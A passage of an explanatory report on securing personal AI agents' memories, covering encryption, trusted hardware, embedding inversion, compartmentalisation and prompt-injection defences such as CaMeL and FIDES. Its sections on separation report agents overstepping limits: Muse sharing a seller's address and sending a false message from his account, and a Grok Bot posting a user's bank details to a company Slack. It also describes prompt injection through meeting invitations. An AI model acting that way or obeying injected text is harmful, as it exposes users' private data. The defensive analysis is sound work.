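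Newer models resist some attacks but not others, and a model that resists last year's attacks may still fail against one designed for it. The ADAM and MEXTRA comparisons used models as old as LLaMA 2, so their scores are a poor guide to current products. *Is it my preference?* (October 2026) tested four ways of attacking an agent through its memory on two GPT-5.6 models. Two never extracted private data from either model. A third succeeded 22% and 37% of the time, and the paper's new method succeeded 50% and 57% of the time.

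Companies also fix the vulnerabilities researchers report, as Anthropic did with link-following. Piet and colleagues note that most earlier demonstrations worked only briefly before a company fixed the vulnerability. A published success rate may therefore not apply to the current version of a product.

A low success rate can still matter when an attack is very easy to repeat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker emails a million people and 2% of them have an agent that reads and sends their mail. If the attack works on one agent in 200, it succeeds against 100 people. Extrapolating from a laboratory success rate of 80% would have given 16,000. Once the provider noticed the pattern, it could block the email for everyone, which is harder with malware on people's own computers.

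There seems to be no confirmed case of a criminal using any of these methods to steal what an AI assistant remembers about a person. The "real-world attacks" that Piet and colleagues cite are demonstrations by security researchers on products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Tencent writes that its threat monitoring "uncovered" the letter-by-letter method, but describes no victims.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Paul's chat looked normal while it leaked his details, and a victim of later fraud would have little reason to suspect an assistant. Criminals may also have little need for these methods yet, since an infostealer can copy an agent's notes from a laptop without fooling a model.

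## What encryption protects and what it cannot

If an infostealer copies an agent's encrypted notes but not the key, the thief can't read them. But the agent and the language model behind it have to read the notes to use them, so any practical scheme leaves the text readable somewhere. An attacker who reaches that place does not need to break the encryption. Where it is depends largely on who holds the key.

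### Keys on the disk and keys with the provider

FileVault on a Mac and BitLocker on Windows encrypt everything on the disk. If an agent has saved a note about Thursday's hospital scan on such a laptop, a thief who steals the laptop while it is switched off gets only scrambled data. After the user logs in, the system decrypts any file that a program opens, so the agent can read the note, and so can an infostealer running under the same account. The agent usually sends the note over an encrypted connection to a model on a company's servers, where it becomes readable again, and the answer comes back to the same unlocked disk.

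With a cloud assistant, the provider holds the key. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the company encrypts users' content in storage and in transit. The note is therefore unreadable in the database and on its way across the internet, but readable on the servers that look it up and run the model, and on the user's screen. This protects it from someone who steals a disk or a backup without its key, but not from an employee who can use the key or an intruder who steals it, as happened with the outer layer of LastPass's backups. A thief with a stolen login session doesn't need the key, because the provider decrypts the chats for anyone who appears to be the user.

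A provider that can read its users' chats may also have to hand them over. In November 2025 OpenAI was resisting a demand by The New York Times, which is suing the company, for 20 million ChatGPT conversations (OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) gives its side). OpenAI was removing identifying details from the chats. Encryption at rest could not block the demand because OpenAI had the key.

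Some features that look like encryption only hide data from view. In October 2026 ChatGPT gained locked chats, which stay out of the normal history and search until the user unlocks them with a four-digit PIN or the device. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), locking a chat does not change the user's retention settings. In workplace accounts, locked chats also remain in the message logs available through OpenAI's compliance system (OpenAI, 2026). The lock helps against someone who borrows an unlocked phone, but not against someone who breaks into OpenAI's systems.

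An assistant can also move text from stronger to weaker protection. Since August, ChatGPT's Mac app has been able to read Apple Messages, including iMessages, which Apple encrypts end to end. Fortune (2026) reports that conversations about these messages stay on the user's computer by default. If the user stores a conversation in the cloud, the messages in it fall under ChatGPT's retention rules and may be used in its saved memories.

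### Why an agent's notes are nearly always unlocked

A password vault that its owner opens for ten minutes a day is readable 0.7% of the time. An agent that answers email around the clock must be able to read its notes at any moment, so they are effectively always readable. Encryption at rest then protects the notes only from an attacker who steals the storage without also getting into the running system or tricking the agent.

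A designer could instead keep the notes encrypted and have the user unlock them for each session. Microsoft has tried this with Recall, a search tool for Windows, and researchers have had time to attack it.

### How Microsoft rebuilt Recall

Windows Recall saves a screenshot every few seconds, along with the text in it, so users can later find something they saw. In June 2024 the security researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that other programs could extract everything from its unencrypted database, and Microsoft put the launch on hold (iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*). Disk encryption did not protect the data, because the user had already unlocked the disk by logging in.

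Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new design, which reached users in April 2025:

1. Windows encrypts each screenshot with its own key. A security chip in the computer protects the keys and ties them to one user's login.
2. To search, the user has to show a face or fingerprint.
3. Recall then decrypts and searches the data inside an enclave, an area of memory that even the computer's administrator cannot read.
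4. The enclave passes the results to an ordinary program, which displays them.
5. After a while the permission expires and the user has to authenticate again.

The screenshots are therefore readable both inside the enclave and in the program that displays them. In 2026 Hagenah attacked the display program. His new tool inserts its own code into that program without administrator rights and waits for the user to unlock Recall. It then requests the data through Recall's normal interfaces and receives it decrypted. According to Windows Central, the tool can keep its access long after the user has stopped using Recall.

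Hagenah called the enclave "rock solid" and did not break the encryption. PC Gamer quotes his view that the fundamental problem is "sending decrypted content to an unprotected process for rendering". He also found that a program could extract some screenshots and delete Recall's data without authentication.

Microsoft closed Hagenah's report on 3 April, replying that the behaviour fits Recall's documented design. That is partly true, since Microsoft had already called the display program untrusted in its 2024 description. But in the same description, it said the expiring permission restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with the user's login, which is what Hagenah's tool does.

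The redesign still made theft harder. An infostealer that copies files and leaves now gets only encrypted screenshots, whereas in 2024 it would have got the whole history. To read the history, malware has to stay on the computer until the user opens Recall, which gives antivirus software more time to find it. Someone who never opens Recall is fairly safe from this attack. A personal agent would benefit less from the same design, because the agent takes the place of the display program and stays unlocked all day.

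### ChatGPT's Computer History leaves its notes in plain text

On 13 August 2026 OpenAI released Computer History, a feature of the ChatGPT app for Macs with much the same purpose as Recall. It uses the Mac's accessibility features to record clicks, typed text, window titles and text on the screen, and takes no screenshots. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* cites a test in which two hours of normal use produced about 3,500 records.

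The records first go into a folder that only ChatGPT and any other app the user has approved can open. The app sends them to OpenAI's servers, where a model summarises them. The app then saves the summaries on the Mac as plain-text files. OpenAI says that it does not keep the records on its servers and that the app deletes the copies on the Mac within 48 hours. The summaries stay until the user deletes them. When ChatGPT uses a summary, OpenAI stores that text on its servers under the same rules as the rest of the chat.

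The summaries, which last longest and are easiest to read, have the weakest protection. OpenAI warns that they are not encrypted and that other programs under the same user account may be able to read them, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*. FileVault protects them while the Mac is switched off, but once it is running, an infostealer can copy them without waiting for a fingerprint, as it would have to with Recall.

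OpenAI has had this problem before. In July 2024 the developer Pedro José Pereira Vieito showed that other programs could read ChatGPT's conversations on a Mac. The app stored them as plain text until an update fixed this (MacRumors' *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text* (2024)). OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the documentation for the feature that Computer History replaced, also warned that other programs could read the feature's files. Plain text lets owners check and correct the notes in any editor, but an app could also let them view and edit the notes after a fingerprint check.

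Computer History is off by default and needs a Pro, Business or Enterprise subscription. At work, an administrator has to allow it first. Since 20 August it has also been available to Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any encryption of the summaries in its release notes through the end of October. Kaspersky, which sells security software for Macs, advises users to exclude private messaging and finance apps, and advises doctors and lawyers to limit the feature or turn it off.

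### If only the user has the key

OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that its long-term plans included "client-side encryption" for ChatGPT messages, which would prevent even OpenAI from reading them, as with a password vault. The company does not seem to have released this yet.

Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* explains why encryption is harder for a chatbot than for a messaging app. A messaging company can carry messages without reading them, but a chatbot company often runs the model, which makes it a party to the conversation. Long-term memory makes encryption harder still, because the provider's software has to search old notes for relevant ones.

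The user's phone could search the notes, which would stay encrypted on the provider's servers. The phone would decrypt them, find the hospital scan, and send only that entry to the model in readable form. This would limit what an intruder at the provider could see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a store holds 2,000 entries and the model receives 20 a day, with no repeats. An intruder who watched for a week would see 140 entries, or 7% of the store. If the provider held the key, an intruder who obtained it could copy everything in minutes.

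The agent could then work only when the phone was on and able to unlock the notes. If the key came from a password, a thief with a copy of the store could also try to guess the password, as with the LastPass vaults. Running the model on the phone as well would keep the notes away from the provider altogether, but a phone can't run the largest models.

Homomorphic encryption could in principle let a server compute on encrypted text without decrypting it, but it needs so much extra computing that companies use it mainly for simple lookups.

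### Processing that the provider cannot watch

Another option is a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that shields data from the machine's operator while a program works on it. The text is readable inside the environment, but in theory the company that owns the server can't read it.

Apple built its Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, on this idea. It handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for the user's own device. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), it works roughly like this:

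1. Apple publishes the software that runs on the servers. It records a fingerprint of each version in a public log to which it can add entries but from which it can't remove any.
2. Each server's hardware signs a statement of which software it is running. This is attestation.
3. The user's device compares the statement with the log. If they match, it encrypts the request so that only servers with approved software can read it.
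4. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, sends back an encrypted answer and deletes the data.

If Apple secretly installed a version of the software that copied requests, that version's fingerprint would be missing from the log and users' devices would not send it any data. If Apple put that version in the log, outside researchers could find the change.

WhatsApp's Private Processing does something similar for tasks such as summarising unread messages. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, described the design in April 2025. The phone connects through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Meta, and uses an anonymous credential to prove that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app. It then checks the server's attestation against a log kept by a third party. The phone and the server agree on a temporary key, and the server discards the messages when the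 session ends. Meta's staff cannot log in to the protected machine remotely, and a filter allows only approved kinds of log entry, such as error reports, to leave it.

Users still have to trust that the company that makes the processor has kept its signing keys safe and that the app on their phone actually carries out the checks. Somebody also has to examine the published software, because attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is free of flaws. Meta promised researchers all of the software in compiled form, but the source code, which is easier to read, for only some parts. Meta also lists prompt injection among the attacks that could extract messages from the protected machine.

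Both systems protect a single request and then discard it. An agent's memory has to last for years, so the stored memory needs its own encryption, with a key that only software that has passed attestation can use.

### Attacks that need a hand on the server

Three groups of researchers have recently broken the type of processor protection that such services depend on. Two of the attacks need physical access to the server.

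*Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) uses a circuit board that costs about $50 and sits between the processor and a memory module. The board behaves normally while the computer starts and passes its checks, then quietly redirects the processor to other memory locations. This let the researchers read protected data on Intel processors and defeat attestation on AMD ones. The board works with DDR4, an older kind of memory.

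*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) extended such attacks to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, with equipment costing under $1,000. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the same data at the same location always encrypts to the same result. The researchers recorded this traffic and used it to work out secret keys, including one that Intel machines use for attestation. Someone with that key can sign a statement that a request is going to a protected machine when it is going to an ordinary one. The user's phone would accept the statement and send the data.

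Neither Intel nor AMD intends its products to stop physical attacks of this kind. An attacker would need to open a server in a guarded data centre, install the board and control the machine's software. An ordinary criminal is unlikely to manage this, but an employee or a government with access to the building might. The forged statements worry users more than the breach of a single server, because an attacker could use one compromised machine to make others appear secure.

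*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a flaw in AMD processors to interfere with programs inside a protected virtual machine. The attacker must already control the host's software, as a provider's administrator might, but doesn't need physical access. AMD has issued fixes, so the danger depends on whether providers install them.

None of these papers tested Apple's servers, which use Apple's own chips. Before any of the papers appeared, Meta acknowledged that researchers had "repeatedly demonstrated the ability to bypass" such protection, and that physical attacks might succeed. Meta addresses this partly by making it difficult to target particular users. An attacker who has taken over one machine cannot choose whose messages arrive there, because the relay hides who sent them.

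### Muse's Confidential VM has not arrived

Muse has no such protection yet. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that Meta vice president David Singleton told Wired the company could technically look inside users' virtual machines, though its policies forbid it. He said the promised Confidential VM would run each user's machine in a trusted execution environment, with the keys on the user's side. Meta does not seem to have released it by early December.

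How much encryption will protect depends partly on where the model runs. Muse now sends some data out of the virtual machine to the model, so Meta could still read the notes there unless the model also ran in a protected environment. A permanent virtual machine for a known user is also easier to target than a single anonymous request. An insider who wanted one person's notes might be able to move that person's virtual machine to a server already fitted with a malicious circuit board.

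It is also unclear how Muse would work overnight if only the user has the key. The user's phone could presumably unlock the machine once, and the key would then stay in the machine's protected memory until a restart. A thief who stole the user's session during that time would find the machine unlocked.

### Which attackers each arrangement stops

The table applies when the software works as designed. "Stored copy" means the notes in storage, before the agent sends any of them to a model.

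| Who holds the key | Device thief | Malware on the device | Author of hostile text | Fellow customer | Provider insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk (Computer History's summaries) | Stopped if the device is off | Not stopped | Not stopped | Cannot reach local files | Cannot reach local files, but can read what goes to the model |
| Provider (ChatGPT, Muse today) | Not stopped if the app is logged in | Not stopped if it steals the session | Not stopped | Stopped by other barriers, not by the key | Not stopped |
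| Operating system's key store (Recall) | Stopped unless the thief has the PIN | Has to wait for the user to unlock | Not stopped | Cannot reach local files | Cannot reach local files |
| User (password vaults) | Stopped while the vault is locked | Not stopped after unlocking | Not stopped | Cannot read the stored copy | Cannot read the stored copy |
| Trusted execution environment (Confidential VM, as planned) | Not stopped if the app is logged in | Not stopped if it steals the session | Not stopped | Mostly stopped | Mostly stopped, except by hardware attacks or flawed software |

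The arrangements in the last two rows protect best against a break-in at the provider, which could expose millions of people at once. They add little for someone whose laptop is already infected, and no choice of key holder prevents attacks made through hostile text.

Isolation between virtual machines is the main defense against other customers on the same host. Encrypted memory adds a second barrier, since an attacker who escapes from one virtual machine to the host would find other users' memory unreadable.

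### Why the search index needs the same protection

Software can turn the embeddings in an agent's search index back into text, so the index needs encryption as well as the notes. A developer might leave the index readable because embeddings are lists of numbers that look meaningless to a person.

*Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) showed that an attacker could recover between half and 70% of the words in a sentence from its embedding. The method did not recover their order, so the attacker would have had to guess at the meaning.

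*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) went much further, with a program that reconstructs text from a stolen embedding. The program first guesses the text from the embedding, then computes the embedding of its guess and corrects the guess to bring the two embeddings closer. After many rounds of correction, it recovered 92% of 32-token passages (about 24 English words each) exactly. It also recovered patients' full names from the embeddings of medical notes.

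Longer texts are harder to rebuild, but memory entries are short. "Hospital scan Thursday 9:00, keep morning free" is well under 32 tokens.

The attacker in that study had to be able to run the model that made the embeddings. Jha, Zhang and colleagues largely removed this requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) by training a program to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, without any examples of the same text embedded by both. They could then infer diseases in patient records and some of the content of company emails. This does not reveal the exact wording, but knowing a patient's disease may be enough for extortion.

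If the readable notes are in the same folder as the index, as they often are on a home computer, a thief doesn't need to reconstruct them from the index. Reconstruction matters more when a provider encrypts the notes but sends the index to a separate search company, or deletes a note at the user's request but forgets to delete its index data. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to each embedding made exact reconstruction much harder and barely affected search, though an attacker who expected the noise might do better. Microsoft took a safer approach with Recall, where Windows encrypts the index and searches it only inside the enclave.

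### What stronger encryption costs

A user who forgets a cloud account password can usually get back in because the provider still has the key to the data. If only the user has the key, losing it means losing years of notes. Designers therefore add a recovery method, which an attacker can also try. After setup, Recall accepts a PIN so that a broken fingerprint reader doesn't lock the owner out for good, but a thief who has watched the owner type the PIN can use it too. Several of the attacks on password managers' servers also exploited account recovery.

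A provider that can't read chats also finds it harder to notice misuse. OpenAI plans to have automated systems look for safety problems and send only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers. Some text would therefore still be exposed, and users would have to trust the rules for selecting it. The provider would also see less of what a hijacked agent was doing. Ordinary repairs get harder too, as Meta found with Private Processing, because detailed error logs can leak the messages the system is supposed to protect.

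To sync notes that only the user can decrypt, every device needs a way to get the key, and each one gives malware another place to find it. Recall's data instead stays on one PC, so its owner cannot search it from a phone. ChatGPT users face a similar choice with longer tasks in the desktop app, where local conversations stay on the computer and cloud ones appear on every device.

Speed seems to be a smaller problem than it once was. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that running a language model in the chips' protected mode slowed most typical requests by less than 7%, and the largest models hardly at all. Hardware requirements can be a bigger obstacle. Recall runs only on certain newer computers, and Windows Central noted in 2024 that most PCs would not qualify.

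## Separating memories, credentials and the power to act

Encrypted notes are still readable wherever the agent works, so a designer who expects an attacker to hijack the agent also has to limit what the agent can reach. Four separations help, and they stop different attacks.

| Separation | What it mainly stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Between users | A fellow customer of the same service | Attacks through the user's own agent |
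| Between areas of one person's life, such as work and health | An intruder in one area, or an agent that mixes them up | Anything that goes through a login or computer the areas share |
| Between the model and the real credentials | An outsider who tricks the agent into revealing a password or token | Misuse of the account through the agent |
| Between reading private data and sending data out | Exfiltration by prompt injection | Leaks in messages that the rules allow |

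### Keeping users apart

Muse gives each user a separate computer in the cloud, as does Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXSI (formerly SpaceXAI). Microsoft recommends using deterministic systems, which apply the same fixed rules every time, to control who can access which memories. Telling the model not to reveal other people's memories is much weaker protection, because someone may find a wording that gets around the instruction.

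Users can't easily tell whether the barrier is working. One Meta employee's Muse started talking about picking up a coffee table, which raised fears of a "possible cross-account context leak". Ma (2026) reports in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* that these out-of-context messages were confirmed as hallucinations. A member of Meta's AI team blamed built-in prompts that encourage Muse to start conversations between sessions.

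Separation is harder when several people share an agent on purpose. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) describes a shared version of Grok Bot that keeps separate memories for each colleague but uses the same skills, or saved instructions, for all of them. If the bot wrote a skill while helping one person, the skill could expose that person's details to everyone else. The bot can also join a Slack channel, where all the members see its answers.

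### One request inside Muse

Suppose a user asks Muse to decline the meeting that clashes with Thursday's hospital scan. According to Sheasha, who describes the system as it was at launch, and SiliconANGLE, the request goes through these parts:

1. The user's app connects directly to the user's virtual machine over a secure link.
2. The agent program works inside a container, a closed-off area of that machine with its own files and network connection. The container also holds the user's workspace and the tools the agent runs. A program with full control of the container has no special rights on the rest of the machine. It also can't inspect the programs outside or reconfigure the network.
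3. The agent sends the model the text it needs to decide what to do. A safety service outside the container uses separate AI models to check the requests and replies for signs of prompt injection.
4. Sending the refusal requires access to the user's mail account. The agent never sees the real credential, because a service outside the container handles it.
5. A program called Sentinel, which the agent cannot override, checks the outgoing action. If an existing policy allows it, the message goes out. Otherwise Sentinel asks the user to approve it.

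The container is designed on the assumption that the agent will sometimes read hostile text and obey it. When that happens, the attacker controls a program with few rights and no passwords, and still has to get each action past Sentinel.

The agent still needs the user's notes inside the container to do its job. A hijacked Muse could therefore read about the scan as easily as an uncompromised one, and the user would depend on Sentinel to keep that information from leaving the container.

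### Keeping the keys away from the model

The service that handles Muse's credentials is a credential broker, a program that uses a password or token on the agent's behalf without showing it to the model. Vellum documents a simple version for its AI assistant. The model refers to a credential by a label, such as the name of the service, and the broker uses the real value when it carries out the request. Vellum's *Security* explains that each credential also has a list of permitted tools and websites. If hostile text tells the agent to send a mail token to an unknown site, the model has no token to send, and the broker refuses to use the token there.

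OpenAI does something similar for apps that people connect to ChatGPT. Its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), which describes its business service, states that OpenAI encrypts the refresh tokens it stores, uses them to create short-lived access tokens, and never puts either kind in the model's input. OpenAI published the paper in June, before it launched Dots, so Dots may work differently.

A broker can't protect a secret that the user types into a chat, as two people in Garimella's study did. Vellum's software scans incoming messages and rejects any that contain text that looks like a key. It checks for known patterns and unusually random strings, so it could presumably miss a password made of ordinary words.

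The broker's credential store is also an attractive target, as the theft of Drift's tokens showed. Hiding credentials from the model protects them from people who can only talk to the agent, but the provider still has to protect the broker against other attacks.

### What a hijacked agent can still do

Hiding the mail token from an agent doesn't by itself protect the mail. An attacker who hijacks the agent doesn't need to steal the token if the agent will search the mailbox when asked.

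Sentinel's protection against this is only as strict as the user's policies. Suppose the user lets Muse answer meeting invitations without asking. An outsider could send an invitation with hidden instructions to include the reason for any refusal. The reply would pass a check on the type of action and the recipient, because it would look like the replies the user had already allowed. A check on the content might catch it, but the checker would have to judge whether mentioning a hospital is appropriate, which the agent had already misjudged. Meta evidently takes the risk seriously, since it offers researchers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single Muse user.

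An agent can cause similar harm without an attacker. In September, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, put Muse in charge of selling a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. Within a day, the buyer was outside his house late at night, and Muse sent a message from Robb's account claiming that Robb was there. Robb knew nothing about it, according to Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*.

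Every step was a normal part of selling something, and sellers often have to give out an address. The mistake was giving it out without checking with Robb. A policy that lets an agent send messages about a sale is therefore too broad if it lets the agent share the address as well as discuss the price.

### Separate memories for work and home

People can reduce such mistakes by giving an agent less to mix up. ChatGPT and Claude let users group related chats into projects. In August 2025, OpenAI added a project-only memory setting that lets chats in a project draw on each other but not on memories from outside it. Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project.

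Grok Bot separates memory by role. A user can create one bot to manage expenses and another to recruit staff, each with its own conversation and memory. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*, the product's documentation, adds that copying a bot does not copy what it has learned.

But all of a user's bots work on the same cloud computer, where they share files, browser sessions and the credentials for command-line tools. Every bot can use any service the user connects through a plugin. The bots can also send each other messages and join group chats. If the user deletes a bot, its files and logins may stay on the computer for the others to use. Cursor warns users not to put a credential on that computer if any of their bots shouldn't have it.

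The entrepreneur and investor Shane Mac learned why this matters in early October 2026, when an agent he had asked to review his bank accounts every month posted its first report to his company's Slack, according to WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?* The post appeared under his own name in a channel for executives. It listed his balances and expenses, including septic tank drains for a home gym in a barn. When Mac complained, the Grok Bot apologised and offered to delete the post, according to Tangermann's *Man Says He Was Mortified* (2026).

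Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, links the leak to the computer that Mac's agents shared. Separate memories help little when bots share a computer, because a bot with no notes about the user's company can still post to the company's Slack if another bot's login is open in the browser. Cursor's broker keeps plugin tokens away from the bots, but that was no safeguard either, because a bot can use a plugin without seeing its token.

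To keep the bank accounts separate from work, a user would need a second account with its own computer and connections. The user would also have to set up two agents, and neither could help with a task that needs access to both work and bank accounts, such as claiming back a work expense paid with a personal card.

### Rules that follow the data

Another approach, information-flow control, lets one agent handle both areas but restricts where each fact can go. It attaches labels to data, and a program outside the model checks them before the agent sends anything out. One label lists who may read the data. Another records whether the data came from a trusted source, such as the user, or from text an outsider could have written, such as an incoming email.

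When the agent combines two pieces of data, A and B, the result gets the stricter label of the two:

readers(result) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

The symbol ∩ means the people on both lists. If either piece is untrusted, so is the result. The program then allows a message only if every recipient is on the list of readers.

With these rules, a bank balance that only Mac may read could not go to a channel with other members. The program could enforce this without interpreting the balance or predicting what Mac would want. But the labels would have to carry over at every step. If the agent saved a summary of his spending as a memory entry without its label, the program would have no record that it was private. Microsoft similarly recommends storing a record of where each memory came from.

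Only the user and the hospital may read the note about the hospital scan. The decision to decline the meeting depends on that note, so a strict system would give the refusal the same label and stop the colleague from receiving it. The designer therefore needs an exception, perhaps one that lets colleagues learn only whether the user is free. Even then, a pattern of refusals could reveal private information, as in Li and colleagues' attack.

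#### CaMeL and FIDES

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which splits an agent's work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second has no tools and can only extract facts, such as the time of a meeting, from emails and web pages. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before each action. Hidden instructions in an email might make the second model report the wrong time, but they can't add a step to the program.

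The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat accounts. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. It also used nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent.

The guarantee is more useful than a low attack success rate, because an attacker can't defeat a fixed rule by rewording an email a thousand times. But it covers only what the rules cover, and someone has to write them. A hostile email can still make the agent give its user a false summary. CaMeL also works less well when the plan depends on what an email contains, such as when a user asks the agent to do whatever the landlord's latest message requires.

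*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES labels everything the agent reads and puts untrusted text in a sealed variable, which the main model can pass along but not read. If the main model needs information from the text, a second model without tools reads it and answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes or no cannot contain an instruction, although an attacker may be able to influence which answer comes back. The researchers found that hiding text this way increased the range of AgentDojo tasks that the agent could do securely.

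Personal agents also use websites through a browser, where the contents of the screen normally determine the next click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach by having a model write the whole plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen, so a hostile page can't add new steps. On OSWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated desktop computer, this kept up to 57% of the performance of the leading models, a much larger loss than on AgentDojo. The paper also reports that a page could steer the agent into the wrong branch of a valid plan.

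These tests don't cover an agent that has collected notes for months. CaMeL and FIDES track individual pieces of data, so they are more selective than the blanket ban on sending, which Piet and colleagues tested. To keep that advantage with long-term memory, the software would have to preserve the labels on that data whenever it merged or shortened notes.

### Ten accounts in five compartments

The earlier invented example shows what a user gains by splitting up a store. In that example, one store covering ten $2,000 accounts added $250 a year to the expected loss, of which $200 was direct losses from the accounts and $50 was combined harm.

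Now suppose the user divides the accounts into five compartments of two, and each has its own 1% chance of a breach. One breach costs $4,000, assuming that two accounts are not enough to cause the combined harm. The expected yearly loss is:

5 × 1% × $4,000 = $200

The direct loss is unchanged because each account still faces the same 1% risk, but the worst single loss falls from $25,000 to $4,000.

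| Invented arrangement | Chance of any breach in a year | Chance of losing everything at once | Worst single loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One store | 1% | 1% | $25,000 | $250 |
| Five independent compartments | 4.9% | Negligible | $4,000 | $200 |
| Five compartments, with 0.6 points of each one's risk from a shared login | 2.6% | 0.6% | $25,000 | $230 |
| Five compartments, with all the risk from an agent that can open every one | 1% | 1% | $25,000 | $250 |

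The user with independent compartments has a breach nearly five times as often but can probably recover from each one. This advantage shrinks if some of the risk comes from one login that opens everything, as in the third row. It disappears in the last row, where a hijacked agent can open all five compartments. Mac's bots were close to this arrangement because they had separate memories but shared a computer.

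A mailbox that receives the password resets for all ten accounts has the same effect as a shared login.

It also matters which accounts share a compartment. An agent that schedules meetings needs both email and the calendar, and access to those two may be enough for a thief to cause most of the combined harm. If it is enough to cause all $5,000 of that harm, a breach of that compartment costs $9,000 and the expected loss returns to $250 a year. The worst-case loss is still far below $25,000.

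Dividing the accounts could also make each compartment less secure, because a person with five logins may protect each one less carefully. If the risk per compartment rises above 1.25%, the user loses more on average than with a single store, though never as much in a single breach.

### What separation costs

Approval requests are the most obvious nuisance. Suppose an agent takes 30 outgoing actions a day and the user's policies cover 20 of them. The user gets ten requests a day, or 3,650 a year, nearly all harmless. Someone who reads only one in five carefully has an 80% chance of approving an attack without noticing. Broader policies would reduce the number of requests but also let a hijacked agent do more without asking.

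Approvals work better when they are saved for actions that are rare and hard to undo. Robb used Muse to avoid haggling, so approving every message would have defeated the purpose. Approving a single request before Muse gave out his address would have taken him a few seconds. Cursor advises users to require approval for sending, buying, deleting and publishing, but for an agent that handles email all day, "sending" alone could mean dozens of requests.

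Separate memories also make an agent less helpful. A work agent that has no record of the scan will accept the meeting at half past nine. The user can block out Thursday morning in the work calendar, which reveals very little, but they have to do it by hand each time. Users also have to repeat their preferences, so someone who likes short replies may need to tell five agents.

Properly separating five compartments requires five logins with separate recovery methods, which few people are likely to set up. Most of the benefit may come from the first split, because two compartments of five accounts each would cut the worst direct loss from $20,000 to $10,000 with only one extra login. The natural choice is to keep money or health apart from everything else, since an agent can do a lot of useful work without either.

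Some companies are making that choice for their customers. Ma reports that JPMorgan Chase will not let agents access customers' accounts and act for them, and that Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site. The bank's customers don't have to do anything to keep their accounts separate from an agent, but they have to pay bills without its help. The separation is also incomplete if the agent can read the user's email, because statements and payment alerts often arrive there.

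## Saving less and deleting it sooner

A thief can't take a note that the agent never saved or has already erased. Memory minimization means saving fewer facts, in less detail, for less time. Unlike encryption or separation, it works even against an employee of the provider who has every key. But it does little if the agent stays connected to a mailbox that contains the same facts, and it leaves the agent with less information to work with.

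### Five ways to shrink one entry

Take the entry "hospital scan Thursday 9:00, keep morning free". A designer can reduce it at five points.

| Method | What the store holds | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the category | Nothing | It accepts the clashing meeting, unless the scan is also in the calendar |
| Save a coarser fact | "Busy Thursday until noon" | It can't remind the user to bring the referral letter |
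| Look the fact up at its source | "Check the calendar before accepting meetings" | It can't answer when the calendar connection fails |
| Let the entry expire | The full entry until Thursday noon, then nothing | It can't say later when the scan was |
| Delete on request | The full entry until the user objects | Whatever depended on the entry |

According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude already leaves sensitive subjects such as health or beliefs out of its memory by default, though users can switch them on. A filter like this has to recognise the subject, which is easy when the user mentions a "scan" and harder when they write "keep Thursday free for Dr Patel". It also blocks facts the user would want remembered, such as a nut allergy the agent needs to know about when it orders dinner.

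Storing less specific facts makes people harder to identify. In the earlier example of the Berlin engineer, only one person matched all the clues. If the store had recorded "married" instead of "wife called Maria", the thief could have been left with at least 40 people with that job title, before ruling out anyone unmarried.

Looking facts up instead of saving them protects against someone who copies only the notes. A thief who has the calendar token, or who controls the agent, can look up the scan too. If the source is an email, the agent has to read the mailbox again each time, which exposes it again to any instructions hidden there. The software must also keep the retrieved text out of its logs, since logging it would create another stored copy.

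Deletion on request requires the most from the user. ChatGPT saves nearly all its memory entries without being asked, so most people would not know what to ask it to delete.

### What a 30-day limit does

If an agent saves entries at a steady rate and each lasts equally long, the size of the store settles at:

entries in the store = entries saved per day × days each entry lasts

At an assumed 10 entries a day, a 30-day limit holds the store at 300. Without a limit it reaches 3,650 in a year.

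| Rule | After 30 days | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 300 | 3,650 | 18,250 |
| Delete everything after 30 days | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Delete after 30 days, but keep one entry a day permanently | 300 | 635 | 2,095 |

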